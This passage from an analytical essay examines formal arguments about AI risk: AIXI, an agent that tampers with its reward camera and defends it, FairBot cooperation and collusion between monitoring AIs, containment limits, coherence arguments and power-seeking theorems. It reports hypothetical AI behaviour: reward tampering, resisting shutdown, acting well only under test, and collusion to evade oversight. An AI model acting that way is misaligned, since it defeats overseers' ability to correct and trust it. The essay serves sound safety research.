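where q runs over the remaining programs, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(π, q) is the total reward that π would earn if q were the true world.

Suppose only two programs fit the agent's observations, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so the agent in effect gives it a probability of 80%. One policy earns 5 if the shorter program is true and nothing if the longer one is, so its expected value is 0.8 × 5 = 4. Another policy earns 3 if the shorter program is true and 10 if the longer one is. The agent follows this second policy because its expected value is higher, at 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4.

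AIXI has to do this for infinitely many programs. Some of them run forever without producing the next observation, and no general method can identify all of these, so no computer could run AIXI, however fast it was. Hutter calls this the model's major drawback. His remedy is a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. AIXItl itself takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per cycle. If l is 100, which is about 13 characters of text, a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need some 40,000 years per action, even with t set to 1. Hutter argues that AIXItl is superior to any other agent limited to time t and length l. But it takes vastly longer than those agents, so this doesn't mean it is the best agent for the time it uses.

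AIXI appealed to people worried about AI because it is extremely capable by construction and its motives are simple. It does whatever raises its expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose.

Apart from its speed, AIXI differs from a real machine because it exists outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic". AIXI considers only computable worlds, and because it is not itself computable, none of those worlds can contain it. It can predict that its rewards will stop, but it can't represent itself as a computer that somebody might take apart. AIXI alone is therefore not enough to predict how a machine would protect its own hardware.

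### Why study an agent that nobody can build

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a good reason for studying such agents anyway. If nobody can say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computation, faster computers won't solve it. Its researchers used chess as an example. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly, by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Computers didn't beat the world champion until 1997, but after Shannon people knew what they were trying to approximate.

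Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, illustrated the contrast in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) with a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew what program to give it. Hutter had similarly observed, in discussing AIXI, that unlimited computation makes perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because the driving problem is hard even to define.

This is a defence of using unlimited agents to find out which ideas are missing, but it doesn't justify predicting that a limited machine will behave as the unlimited one would. Every chess computer since Shannon described a perfect player has made blunders that the perfect player would not. Applying a result about unlimited agents to a limited machine requires showing that the machine's limits make no difference to that result.

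### Agents that interfere with their own reward

The best-known attempt to do this for a danger from AI is Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They consider "a formal idealized agent" that must learn its goal from the rewards it receives.

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary for the public, gives the example of an agent that gets a reward when its camera detects a human smile. The agent's past rewards could have come from people smiling or from the camera registering a smile, and everything it has seen fits both explanations. It can test them by gluing a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. If the reward arrives, the agent has learned that it doesn't need people to smile, and from then on it mainly tries to prevent anyone from removing the photograph.

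The argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen restates and defends them, and discusses how each might fail, in a later essay for a forecasting prize, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human | It earns high rewards without ever trying to work out where they come from |
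| It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them | Its training keeps it close to imitating people |
| It has no strong initial bias against the idea that reward comes from the physical signal | It has only ever seen chessboards, so "reward comes from winning" is much the simpler idea |
| It can test the two explanations cheaply | It cares only about the near future, so even a short experiment costs a lot |
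| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Its developers seal it in a room with an operator until its task is over |
| An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win | AI never becomes that capable |

None of these requires unlimited computation. The first requires only human-level hypotheses, so the fact that AIXI can't be run doesn't refute Cohen and his coauthors. Their argument does rely on another kind of unbounded time, a future long enough that small risks are worth removing. Suppose an agent receives one unit of reward a day until something interrupts it, with a one-in-a-million chance of interruption each day. It can expect about a million units. If it halves the risk by building a stronger fortress around its camera, it can expect about two million, and it can always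 use more energy to halve the risk again. If the agent cares only about today's reward, the same fortress adds just half a millionth of a unit to what it can expect. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen describes a design that uses this difference. The agent works in a sealed room and cares only about reward in the current session, which ends before the door opens.

The most disputed question is whether a system trained by reward will try to get reward. AIXI does so by definition. A neural network's developers use reward to adjust it, and it may end up pursuing something else. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, says that such a system often does not adopt the reward as its goal, especially in conditions unlike its training. Cohen replies that some tasks can only be done by trying to get reward. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series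 of unfamiliar video games has to work out what produces reward in each one, and he expects that once it learned this strategy, it would use it elsewhere. His example shows that a versatile agent must be able to investigate its rewards, but not that it would then value reward above everything else.

In his essay, Cohen gives a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails in every dangerously advanced agent of the relevant kind, a figure he describes as deliberately optimistic. He adds up to 48% for governments or other groups preventing such agents and 3% for nobody being careless enough to run one, which brings the chance of survival to at most 61%. These figures are his judgments about developers and politics. The 2022 argument covers only the step from the six assumptions to catastrophe.

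Cohen stated clearly that the result was conditional when he announced the paper that September. His tweet, reproduced by Greek Reporter (2022), mentions "a few (very plausible) assumptions", and the Oxford summary says "subject to several assumptions". The headlines omitted these conditions. Vice's technology site, Motherboard, described a paper "Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity", and the headline of BGR's *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists* said AI would destroy mankind "soon", though the article included Cohen's tweet, which contains the phrase "under the conditions we have identified". Cohen's essay sets no limit on how long the dangerous kind of AI might take to arrive. According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, the dispute that followed was about Hutter's employer. DeepMind said that Hutter had contributed only in a university role, and both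 the company and Cohen asked for a correction on that point.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". This class is wider than the one in the 2022 paper, because it covers any algorithm designed to prefer plans that better serve a goal over a long period, whether or not it learns from reward. Cohen said in the interview that the definition alone doesn't imply a bad outcome, since some agents that fit it would be harmless or even "magnificent". The case for a ban is that nobody knows how to make the harmless kind, and that tests can't be relied on to distinguish harmless agents from dangerous ones, because a capable agent that recognizes a test has a reason to behave well until it is over. The proposal therefore only needs the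 six assumptions to be plausible enough that building such an agent to find out would be reckless, even if they are not all true of every agent it would ban.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter also argue that the danger doesn't extend to all advanced AI. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a program that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. Cohen described the chatbots of 2024 as an "unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners but strong mainly because they imitate human text. Developers have since added more training by reward, particularly on mathematics and programming, so the 2022 argument is more relevant to current systems than it was to those chatbots.

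*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) restates the argument more briefly. It claims that the optimal policy includes preventing humans from turning the agent off, because training maximizes the sum of expected rewards "from now to the end of times". That may be true of the optimal policy, but training stops long before it finds one, and developers usually score a model on tasks that end. An argument for the risk therefore has to be about the policies that training actually produces.

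### Programs that read each other's code

A result about cooperation also assumes unlimited computation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

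The prediction can change if the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies get 2 points each, and neither side would gain by substituting another program. But a single extra comment in one program's code makes both defect.

In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others studied a sturdier program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though it seems that neither could do so until the other did. This follows from a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked what two FairBots would do, and that all of them got it wrong at first.

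1. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, and P would be true.
2. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside the proof system the FairBots use. The system therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
3. Löb's theorem states that whenever such a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.
4. So there is a proof of P. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

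This FairBot has no limit on its search. Against an opponent that always defects, it would look through proofs forever and never make a move. Critch's version, FairBot_k, looks only at proofs of fewer than k characters and defects if it finds none. Löb's theorem doesn't cover proofs of limited length, so he proved a version that does and used it to show that two such programs cooperate if k is large enough. The programs can have different code and different limits, but each must allow a longer search when its opponent's code is longer.

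With the limit, the result holds only if k is large enough. If k is too small, both programs defect, just as ordinary players would. Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem, even for two copies of FairBot_k in one specific proof system. He also lists as unfinished the task of checking whether such a system meets a technical condition that the bounded theorem needs. The search could also require a huge amount of computation. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^130 strings of 100 characters, so trying them all is infeasible and a real program would need a clever way of finding the right proof.

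Critch suggested that this kind of reasoning might matter for AI systems that negotiate or collaborate, since reading another player's code is "trivial for computer systems". But proving something about that code may not be trivial. A neural network's code is mostly a huge table of numbers, and having a copy of the table does not give an agent a short proof of what the network will do. Levine mentions a possible substitute, in which an agent assigns probabilities to statements it has not yet proved and revises them as it calculates.

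Agents often don't have each other's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call full transparency a strong assumption, because a system may only be able to query another, or may have no information except that both come from the same company. They used the proof checker Lean to verify results about programs with limited proof searches, including the outcome of one match that earlier researchers had left open. They then replaced access to the opponent's code with a belief about which program the opponent is likely to be. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, programs that had more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. Cooperation also increased when the researchers let successful programs become more common over time.

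This cooperation can be good or bad, depending on who is cooperating. If one AI is supposed to report another's misconduct, cooperation between them is collusion. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that developers could make collusion less likely by limiting what the two can learn about each other. Cooperation of this kind is mathematically possible without trust or repeated meetings, but AIs won't necessarily reach it, because mutual defection is also stable. AIs can also cooperate without any proofs. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of a 2026 incident in which some AI agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

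### The halting problem and containment

Another result from logic seems to rule out one safety measure, a program that always decides correctly whether running any given program on any given input would harm people. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can write such a program. They start from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure answers this for all programs.

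No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is harmful. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T in a simulation, where T can do no harm, and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops, so one could use a perfect harm checker to find out whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program at all, on input as complex as the state of the world.

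The proof is correct, but it applies to a checker that must handle every possible program with no limit on running time. An engineer has one program to check and can limit how long it runs. If the program must stop after a million steps, the engineer can simulate those steps to see what it does, and repeat this for each possible input if the list of inputs is finite. The halting problem then no longer prevents a computer from answering the question in principle.

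A checker can also reject any program it can't verify. For example, it could allow only programs that come with a proof that they will never send a message outside their own machine. It would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve one that breaks the rule. This is consistent with Turing's theorem, which shows that no checker can judge every program correctly.

This removes an argument that containment is impossible, but it gives no reason to think containment is easy. Even a 1,000-bit input has 2^1000 possible values, far too many to try. A simulation also has to include the people whom the program might persuade or deceive, and somebody has to define harm. These are serious obstacles to containing an advanced AI, and they don't depend on Turing's theorem. Developers can reduce them by building a simpler system or giving it fewer inputs, which would not help with an undecidable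 problem.

### Exact maximization and its approximations

Limits on computation also affect the claim that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. A laptop can work out the best policy for a delivery robot in an office with 300 squares of floor. If the robot must also track whether each of 100 doors is open, the number of states rises to 300 × 2^100, or about 4 × 10^32. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer can solve large cases. Bales reports that expected utility maximization is intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail.

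Bales describes an argument some researchers have made that if no realistic machine can calculate which choices maximize expected utility, none can act as if it maximized expected utility either. A machine that would always choose as a maximizer chooses has, in some way, solved the same problem, since its dispositions amount to a list of the answers.

Bales doesn't think this defeats the coherence argument. An agent can use a coarser description of the world, as the robot would if it ignored the doors, though it will then sometimes run into a closed one. Practical methods may also come close to the right answer. So he suggests a weaker claim, that advanced AI will approximate an agent that maximizes expected utility. The approximation might hold only in the situations the AI is most likely to meet, or where people are most likely to exploit it.

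The weaker claim, that a machine approximately maximizes expected utility, is much easier to believe but less useful for predicting disasters. A machine could closely approximate a maximizer on its everyday tasks, then behave differently when it first gets a chance to take control of its own reward. The difference might make it safer or more dangerous than a maximizer. We can't tell which without knowing how the approximation works, and the weaker claim leaves that out.

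Hutter's own theory has also become more general. Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI pursue a wide class of utility functions over its whole history of actions and observations, whereas the original could only add up rewards. They also address the fact that AIXI's probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than 1, because some of its hypotheses stop making predictions. Suppose it gives a 50% probability to an outcome worth 10 and 30% to one worth 2, which leaves 20% unaccounted for. One interpretation is that the missing 20% is the chance that the agent dies. If death is worth 0, the total is 5 + 0.6 = 5.6. The other interpretation is that the agent doesn't know what happens in those cases. Wyeth and Hutter then use a rule that in effect assigns the missing probability to the worst outcome, here the one worth 2, and the total is 5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 6.

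This version of AIXI therefore needs neither a reward signal nor a precise probability for everything. The agent still cannot be run, but its rule for handling ignorance is slightly easier to compute in theory than ordinary expected utility, in the sense that a program with unlimited time could approximate it better.

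## 2018 to 2021: the objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function

The generalized AIXI can have almost any utility function over its whole history of actions and observations. In 2018 Rohin Shah used this kind of freedom to object to the coherence argument. He argued that if utility may depend on whole histories, every possible agent maximizes some utility function, so we can't infer anything about how an advanced AI will behave from the fact that it will maximize one.

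### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah's proof is very short. A policy π fixes an action π(h) for each history h, where a history is everything that has happened so far. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum possible. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches left, right, right, left maximizes a U that gives one point for each twitch in that sequence. But we constructed U after watching the robot. One LessWrong commenter called this the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

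The formula needs fixing if the robot might be switched off. Suppose the robot will stop after 10 steps, but could run for 100 if it skipped one twitch to plug itself in. Skipping would earn 99 points instead of 10, so the twitching robot would no longer be maximizing U. A researcher who had used the same construction in an earlier paper suggested making the agent forfeit all later points as soon as it departs from π.

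This robot doesn't gather resources or resist being switched off. It satisfies the conclusion of the coherence argument and is harmless, so any danger has to come from something the argument leaves out. Shah also asked readers to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. A superintelligence would presumably be just as dangerous there. But most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are about lotteries, so they would have almost nothing to apply to. The remaining requirement is that the agent rank outcomes consistently, and it would be odd if human extinction followed from that.

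The claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe has the same gap. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and its only error is to assign 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the error could cause nothing worse than a sore toe. The claim makes sense for an agent with a simple, far-reaching goal, and Shah thought an AI that explicitly stored a utility function would probably have such a goal. He also thought people were likely to build AI with goals, because they want things done, but he objected to presenting that expectation as a mathematical result.

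### Putting dates on the fruit

The money pump looks like a counterexample, since its victim seems inconsistent. Suppose an agent has an apple and will pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a banana for a carrot, or a carrot for an apple. A trader offers the three swaps at one, two and three o'clock. The agent accepts them all and ends up with an apple again, three pence poorer. If the outcomes are described only as "apple", "banana" and "carrot", the agent's preferences form the same cycle as those for the mug, the pen and the scarf, and no utility function fits them.

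If each description includes the time, the agent chose a banana at one over an apple at one, a carrot at two over a banana at two, and an apple at three over a carrot at three. These are six different goods, and none of them appears in two comparisons, so there is no cycle. If each of the three chosen goods is worth 1, every other good 0, and a penny 0.1, then making all three trades is worth 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. Keeping the apple all afternoon saves the pennies but is worth only 1, because an apple has value only at three. Someone who wants a change at every meal and is willing to pay for it would behave similarly.

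Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives an everyday example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). A traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted to visit Paris briefly and come back, so this is not a money pump, even though they paid twice and ended up where they started.

The money pump therefore depends on the assumption, which is not among the axioms, that the agent cares about certain outcomes, described in a certain way. In this example, it must care which item it ends up with, and must regard an apple at three o'clock as the same thing as the apple it started with. Savage relied on the same freedom to choose how outcomes are described when he explained away the bathing suit and the tennis racket. As Shah later discovered, the philosopher James Dreier had concluded more generally in the 1990s that no behavior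 can prove that a person's preferences are cyclic, because the options are never exactly the same twice. Dreier proposed asking people whether they see a difference between the options, which is harder to do with a machine that hasn't been built yet.

### Three responses from 2019

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo looked for a definition of coherence under which behavior could be inconsistent. The classical axioms are about preferences between hypothetical lotteries at a single moment, but Yudkowsky's claim is about what people would see a machine do over time, so it needs a different definition.

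Ngo tried two definitions of an outcome. In one, an outcome is the entire history of the universe, and Shah's construction makes all observed behavior consistent. In the other, an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one instant, and a consistent agent acts as if each snapshot had a fixed value. This second definition excludes some sensible goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot can show whether that happened, since the records may be lost or forged. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

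Defining preferences over snapshots of the world doesn't reliably show that the passenger on Yudkowsky's circular taxi ride is incoherent either. The passenger returns slightly older and with new memories, which is strictly a new state. We ignore such differences in people because we know roughly what people care about, but no theorem justifies ignoring them in a machine. Ngo later added two more loopholes. An agent that is indifferent to everything may do anything, and an agent with strange enough beliefs can have a reason for anything it does. He came to doubt that his two definitions were useful, but still held that formal coherence was a poor way to predict real behaviour.

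Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the point to the kinds of AI people might build. A translation program turns one text into another. More knowledge makes it better at this, but however skilled it becomes, it never starts to violate the axioms or need a goal beyond the current sentence. Drexler also argued that a collection of rational agents need not behave like one agent. If three programs rank three plans as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, a majority vote favors X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, so the group's preferences form a cycle even though each program's are consistent. Drexler thought such competition could be useful, since a person can ask one program to criticize another's plan. He accepted that dangerous agents might still emerge from such a system by accident.

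Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, tried to repair Yudkowsky's claim. He proposed treating two histories as the same outcome if nothing that shapes an AI, such as its developers or its training, would ever distinguish them. Ten twitches to the left or right can come in 1,024 different sequences. Nobody cares which one occurs, so they all count as one outcome, and no utility function can single out the sequence the robot produced. If its developers wanted the battery charged, the twitching counts as waste under this proposal.

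This repair works, but it relies on facts about what developers want and what training rewards. Ngo replied that someone who has such facts can argue from them directly and gains little from the theorem. Dai also wrote that Yudkowsky's argument might fail because an AI may meet situations unlike any in its training, or because its designers may want some inconsistency. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley had suggested handling moral uncertainty by making each decision according to a randomly chosen moral theory. Dai warned that a decision made under one theory might rewrite the whole system to favor that theory.

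### The reply that the agent already has goals

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, accepted Shah's proof but thought he had misread his opponents. In her view, the argument starts with an agent that has goals and concludes that expected utility is the right mathematics to describe it. Much of the earlier writing fits her view. Omohundro's 2008 paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals, and Yudkowsky's hospital administrator wants to save lives from the start.

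On this reading the argument is valid, but it no longer gives a reason to expect that advanced AI will have goals. Kosoy had a practical reason to expect this. She thought that protecting the world from hostile AI would take elaborate long-term plans, and that the ability to make them was goal-directed almost by definition. Shah offered Google Maps as an example of a planner that doesn't seek power. Kosoy answered that Google Maps plans with a map it was given, whereas a general intelligence has to build its own model of the world, and any good model would show that resources are useful. That is true, but a system can know that resources would be useful to it and still only give directions.

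John Wentworth and David Lorell built the missing condition into a small theorem in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). Their agent moves between states deterministically, and only its state at a final time T has value. Suppose a robot could reach either the kitchen or the garage from both the hall and the porch. If it ends in the kitchen when it starts in the hall, but in the garage when it starts on the porch, it can't strictly prefer either room. Treating the same room at different times as different outcomes doesn't change this, because only the room it is in at T has value.

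The LessWrong discussion of *Coherence of caches and agents* centers on why the valued outcomes have to be distant. If an agent may value what happens in the very next moment, then whatever it does next can be what it wanted. And if the final state includes a record of the route, then two routes to the kitchen lead to different outcomes, and the theorem can't be used to compare them. A reader's comment on *A simple toy coherence theorem* objects that the proof assumes most of what people wanted it to show, since it starts with an agent that assigns values to outcomes. The same reader complains that people switch between the harmless claim that an AI can be represented as a maximizer and the alarming claim that it will look like one on the inside.

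Yudkowsky replied to Shah much later in a comment on the original post, repeating the argument from his Arbital entry that training removes wasteful circular trades. An AI might in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories full of such trades, but he expected training to remove that preference too, and Shah's robot example doesn't refute that argument.

However, the pressure comes from the scoring. Another commenter described a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market who don't care about the pretend money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. They would pass up easy profits without being inconsistent. Someone else replied that they would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who cared about it. That is true of a market that removes players with no money left, and of training that discards low scorers. If developers score an AI on results, such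 as whether its code passes a test, it is reasonable to assume that it was under pressure to get those results efficiently, but showing that it cares about anything after the test takes a further argument.

### Grace's argument from pressure

Grace thought Shah had answered the wrong question, because consistency can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. Whether it does depends on which goals are likely to begin with. Suppose an agent goes left or right ten times, giving 1,024 possible histories. If we know only that it maximizes a utility function over histories, and every history is equally likely to be its favourite, then each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening, just as it would if the agent moved at random. Grace's argument therefore depends on some goals being more likely than others. She thought they were, because an AI with anything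 like preferences would probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks.

Her other point is that an agent can look consistent from outside and be in conflict inside. Two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. Similarly, a shopping assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing that the owner will go only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. The assistant may have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. But if it wants to save money and get its owner a good membership, and weighs these goals differently each time, it has a reason to change.

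Grace expects such an agent to end up much as it started, but less conflicted. An agent that would trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting to ride dolphins or perform one exact series of twitches. It will waste less, and so pursue its aims more forcefully.

Grace didn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. People still make the inconsistent choices Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which she wrote two weeks later, gives conditions for an agent to reform itself. It must detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, see the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences.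 Its makers might also reform it, or competitors might replace it. One reader noted that an agent could instead learn a simple trick for avoiding the particular trades that cost it money. How consistent AI becomes in practice is an empirical question, and researchers have since tried to measure consistency in language models.

Ngo objected that Grace hadn't explained what an inner preference is. In a footnote, she tried to explain it as a tendency to produce certain outcomes, but that is still a description of behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a video game. One can prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a surgeon designing an artificial liver needs to know about cells and tissues. Another reader replied that a theorem about health points would still help greatly in deciding which patients to treat first.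 Both are right about their own cases, but predicting what goals an AI will form is more like designing the liver than deciding whom to treat first. Bales similarly suggests that working out what goals an AI will have, if any, sometimes matters more than modelling how it decides.

Shah largely agreed with Grace after they discussed it. He accepted that an agent with weak goals has some reason to become one with strong goals, though neither knew how much. But he disputed the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. For example, he doubted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

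Grace thought the pressure towards goal-directedness was at least weakly a pressure towards risk. That holds for agents whose goals already conflict with ours, because wasting less makes them better at getting what they want. But the same process would make the shopping assistant serve its owner better. If an AI gives some weight to stopping when told, becoming consistent could make it stop more reliably, or could remove the habit because it interferes with something the AI values more. Consistency alone doesn't favor either outcome. The agent settles on a price of twelve for the balls because it was already willing to pay between ten and fifteen. Similarly, the danger of the finished agent depends largely on the preferences it began with.

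### Agents that care about their own actions

In a more recent LessWrong post, a writer who signs as "deep" turns Shah's objection into a proposal for safer AI. Even if useful AI must maximize some utility function, people could aim for one that covers the AI's own actions, or only part of the world. Suppose one trading program maximizes only profit. A second program gets a utility of 1 for copying the first program's trade when that trade is legal, and 1 for making no trade when it is illegal. The second program is just as much a maximizer as the first, but it makes only the legal trades. Similarly, a chess program chooses only among legal moves, and it plays far better than any human without ever trying to hack its opponent's computer.

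These examples refute the claim that decision theory rules out such agents, but they don't show that training will produce them. Developers can check a trader's profits every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The post suggests training the profit-seeker first and then a second system to imitate its acceptable actions, which would very roughly double the cost. This doesn't help if the profit-seeker is dangerous before anyone can copy it. Another option is MONA, which rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, so the AI gains nothing from a scheme that takes several steps to work.

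Limiting an AI to part of the world is also harder than the chess example suggests. A commenter on Shah's original post imagined a chess program that learns by trial and error and sometimes uses up its computer's memory. The operating system then shuts down other programs to free memory, which lets the chess program search further and win more often. Training would reward using up memory, even though every chess move was legal and the program had no representation of other programs.

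The later post predicts that companies will want constrained agents, since an unconstrained one could do expensive damage. That incentive could weaken if companies race towards superintelligence or let AI design its successors. The post also leaves open how anyone could tell whether an AI values its constraints for their own sake and would keep them as it became more capable. According to the post, tests of behavior are good enough for current language models but won't be for much more advanced systems.

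## 2019 to 2026: theorems about power-seeking and the fixed list of options

Shah used the example of a twitching robot to show that any behavior maximizes some utility function. But some behaviors may be optimal for far more functions than others. If so, someone who knew nothing about an AI's goals could still reasonably guess what it would do. Shah later worked on a mathematical version of this idea with Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, Critch and two others. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021), they set out to prove that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power.

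In an earlier attempt in 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe divided into regions, where an agent moves resources around to maximize the sum of what the regions are worth to it. According to the philosopher David Thorstad's summary in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to drain it if it can use the resources better elsewhere. Whether it would strip our region depends on how much it cares about what happens here. Turner and his coauthors wanted a result that assumed nothing about what the agent cares about.

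### What the theorems count

Their model is a Markov decision process with a finite list of states. They define an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there. For a reward function R, let V*_R(s, γ) be the highest discounted total reward that an agent starting in state s can expect. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average runs over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can't change that. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

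Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. If it can choose between two states and settle in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

The word "most" has a special meaning here. "Most reward functions favor going right" means that if we take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the rearrangements favor right as favor left. This allows for a tie, though the paper also states when the majority is strict. The definition counts every rearrangement equally, but a footnote says that some may be likelier than others in practice.

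The first main theorem holds for any discount factor. Suppose an agent is at a fork, with a large building on the right and a small one on the left, and can get into either building only by making this choice. Suppose also that relabelling rooms can match everything the agent could do in the small building with something it could do in the large one. Then going right is optimal for most reward functions. Whenever a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of each room on the left and its match on the right gives a reward function that makes right better, so left cannot be better for more reward functions than right.

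Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy. Their second theorem applies more widely, but it assumes that the agent maximizes only its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the state it ends up in, or the cycle of states it ends up repeating, matters. If one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither shares any states with the remaining outcomes worth choosing, then most reward functions lead the agent to the larger set. Shutdown in this model is a single state the agent can never leave. As long as there are other states where it could stay forever, most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal.

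### Five ways of being switched off

In a simple example, an agent must choose one of four doors and stay behind it forever. Three doors lead to a workshop, a library and a garden, and the fourth leads to a cupboard where the agent shuts down. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four destinations in 24 ways. The cupboard gets the 4 in six of them, and in the other 18, or three quarters, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

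Now suppose the cupboard has five shelves, and the modeler lists being off on each shelf as a separate state. Nobody cares which shelf the agent is on, but there are now eight destinations. If their rewards all differ, the workshop, the library or the garden has the highest reward in only three eighths of the possible orderings. The same theorem now implies that most reward functions favor shutdown, although only the modeler's list has changed.

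The conclusion therefore depends on a fixed set of options, and in particular on dividing the states correctly. We can't use the theorem to determine which division is correct, just as the picnicker couldn't use Savage's axioms to determine whether owning a tennis racket was an outcome.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) turns this problem into a mock safety measure. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere in the model. By the first theorem, most reward functions then favor going there, which would mean that we could make AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland.

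A defender of the theorem could answer that any sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but he points out that it abandons the counting argument. If an agent can treat a thousand Dreamland states as one, then we can't use the number of states in a region to infer how likely the agent is to go there.

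The defender could also say that an AI's goals will mostly concern the outside world, which an agent in Dreamland can't affect. That is plausible and would explain why an AI might avoid both Dreamland and shutdown. But it is a premise about the goals that training produces, and with that premise Bostrom's informal argument for survival already works without counting states.

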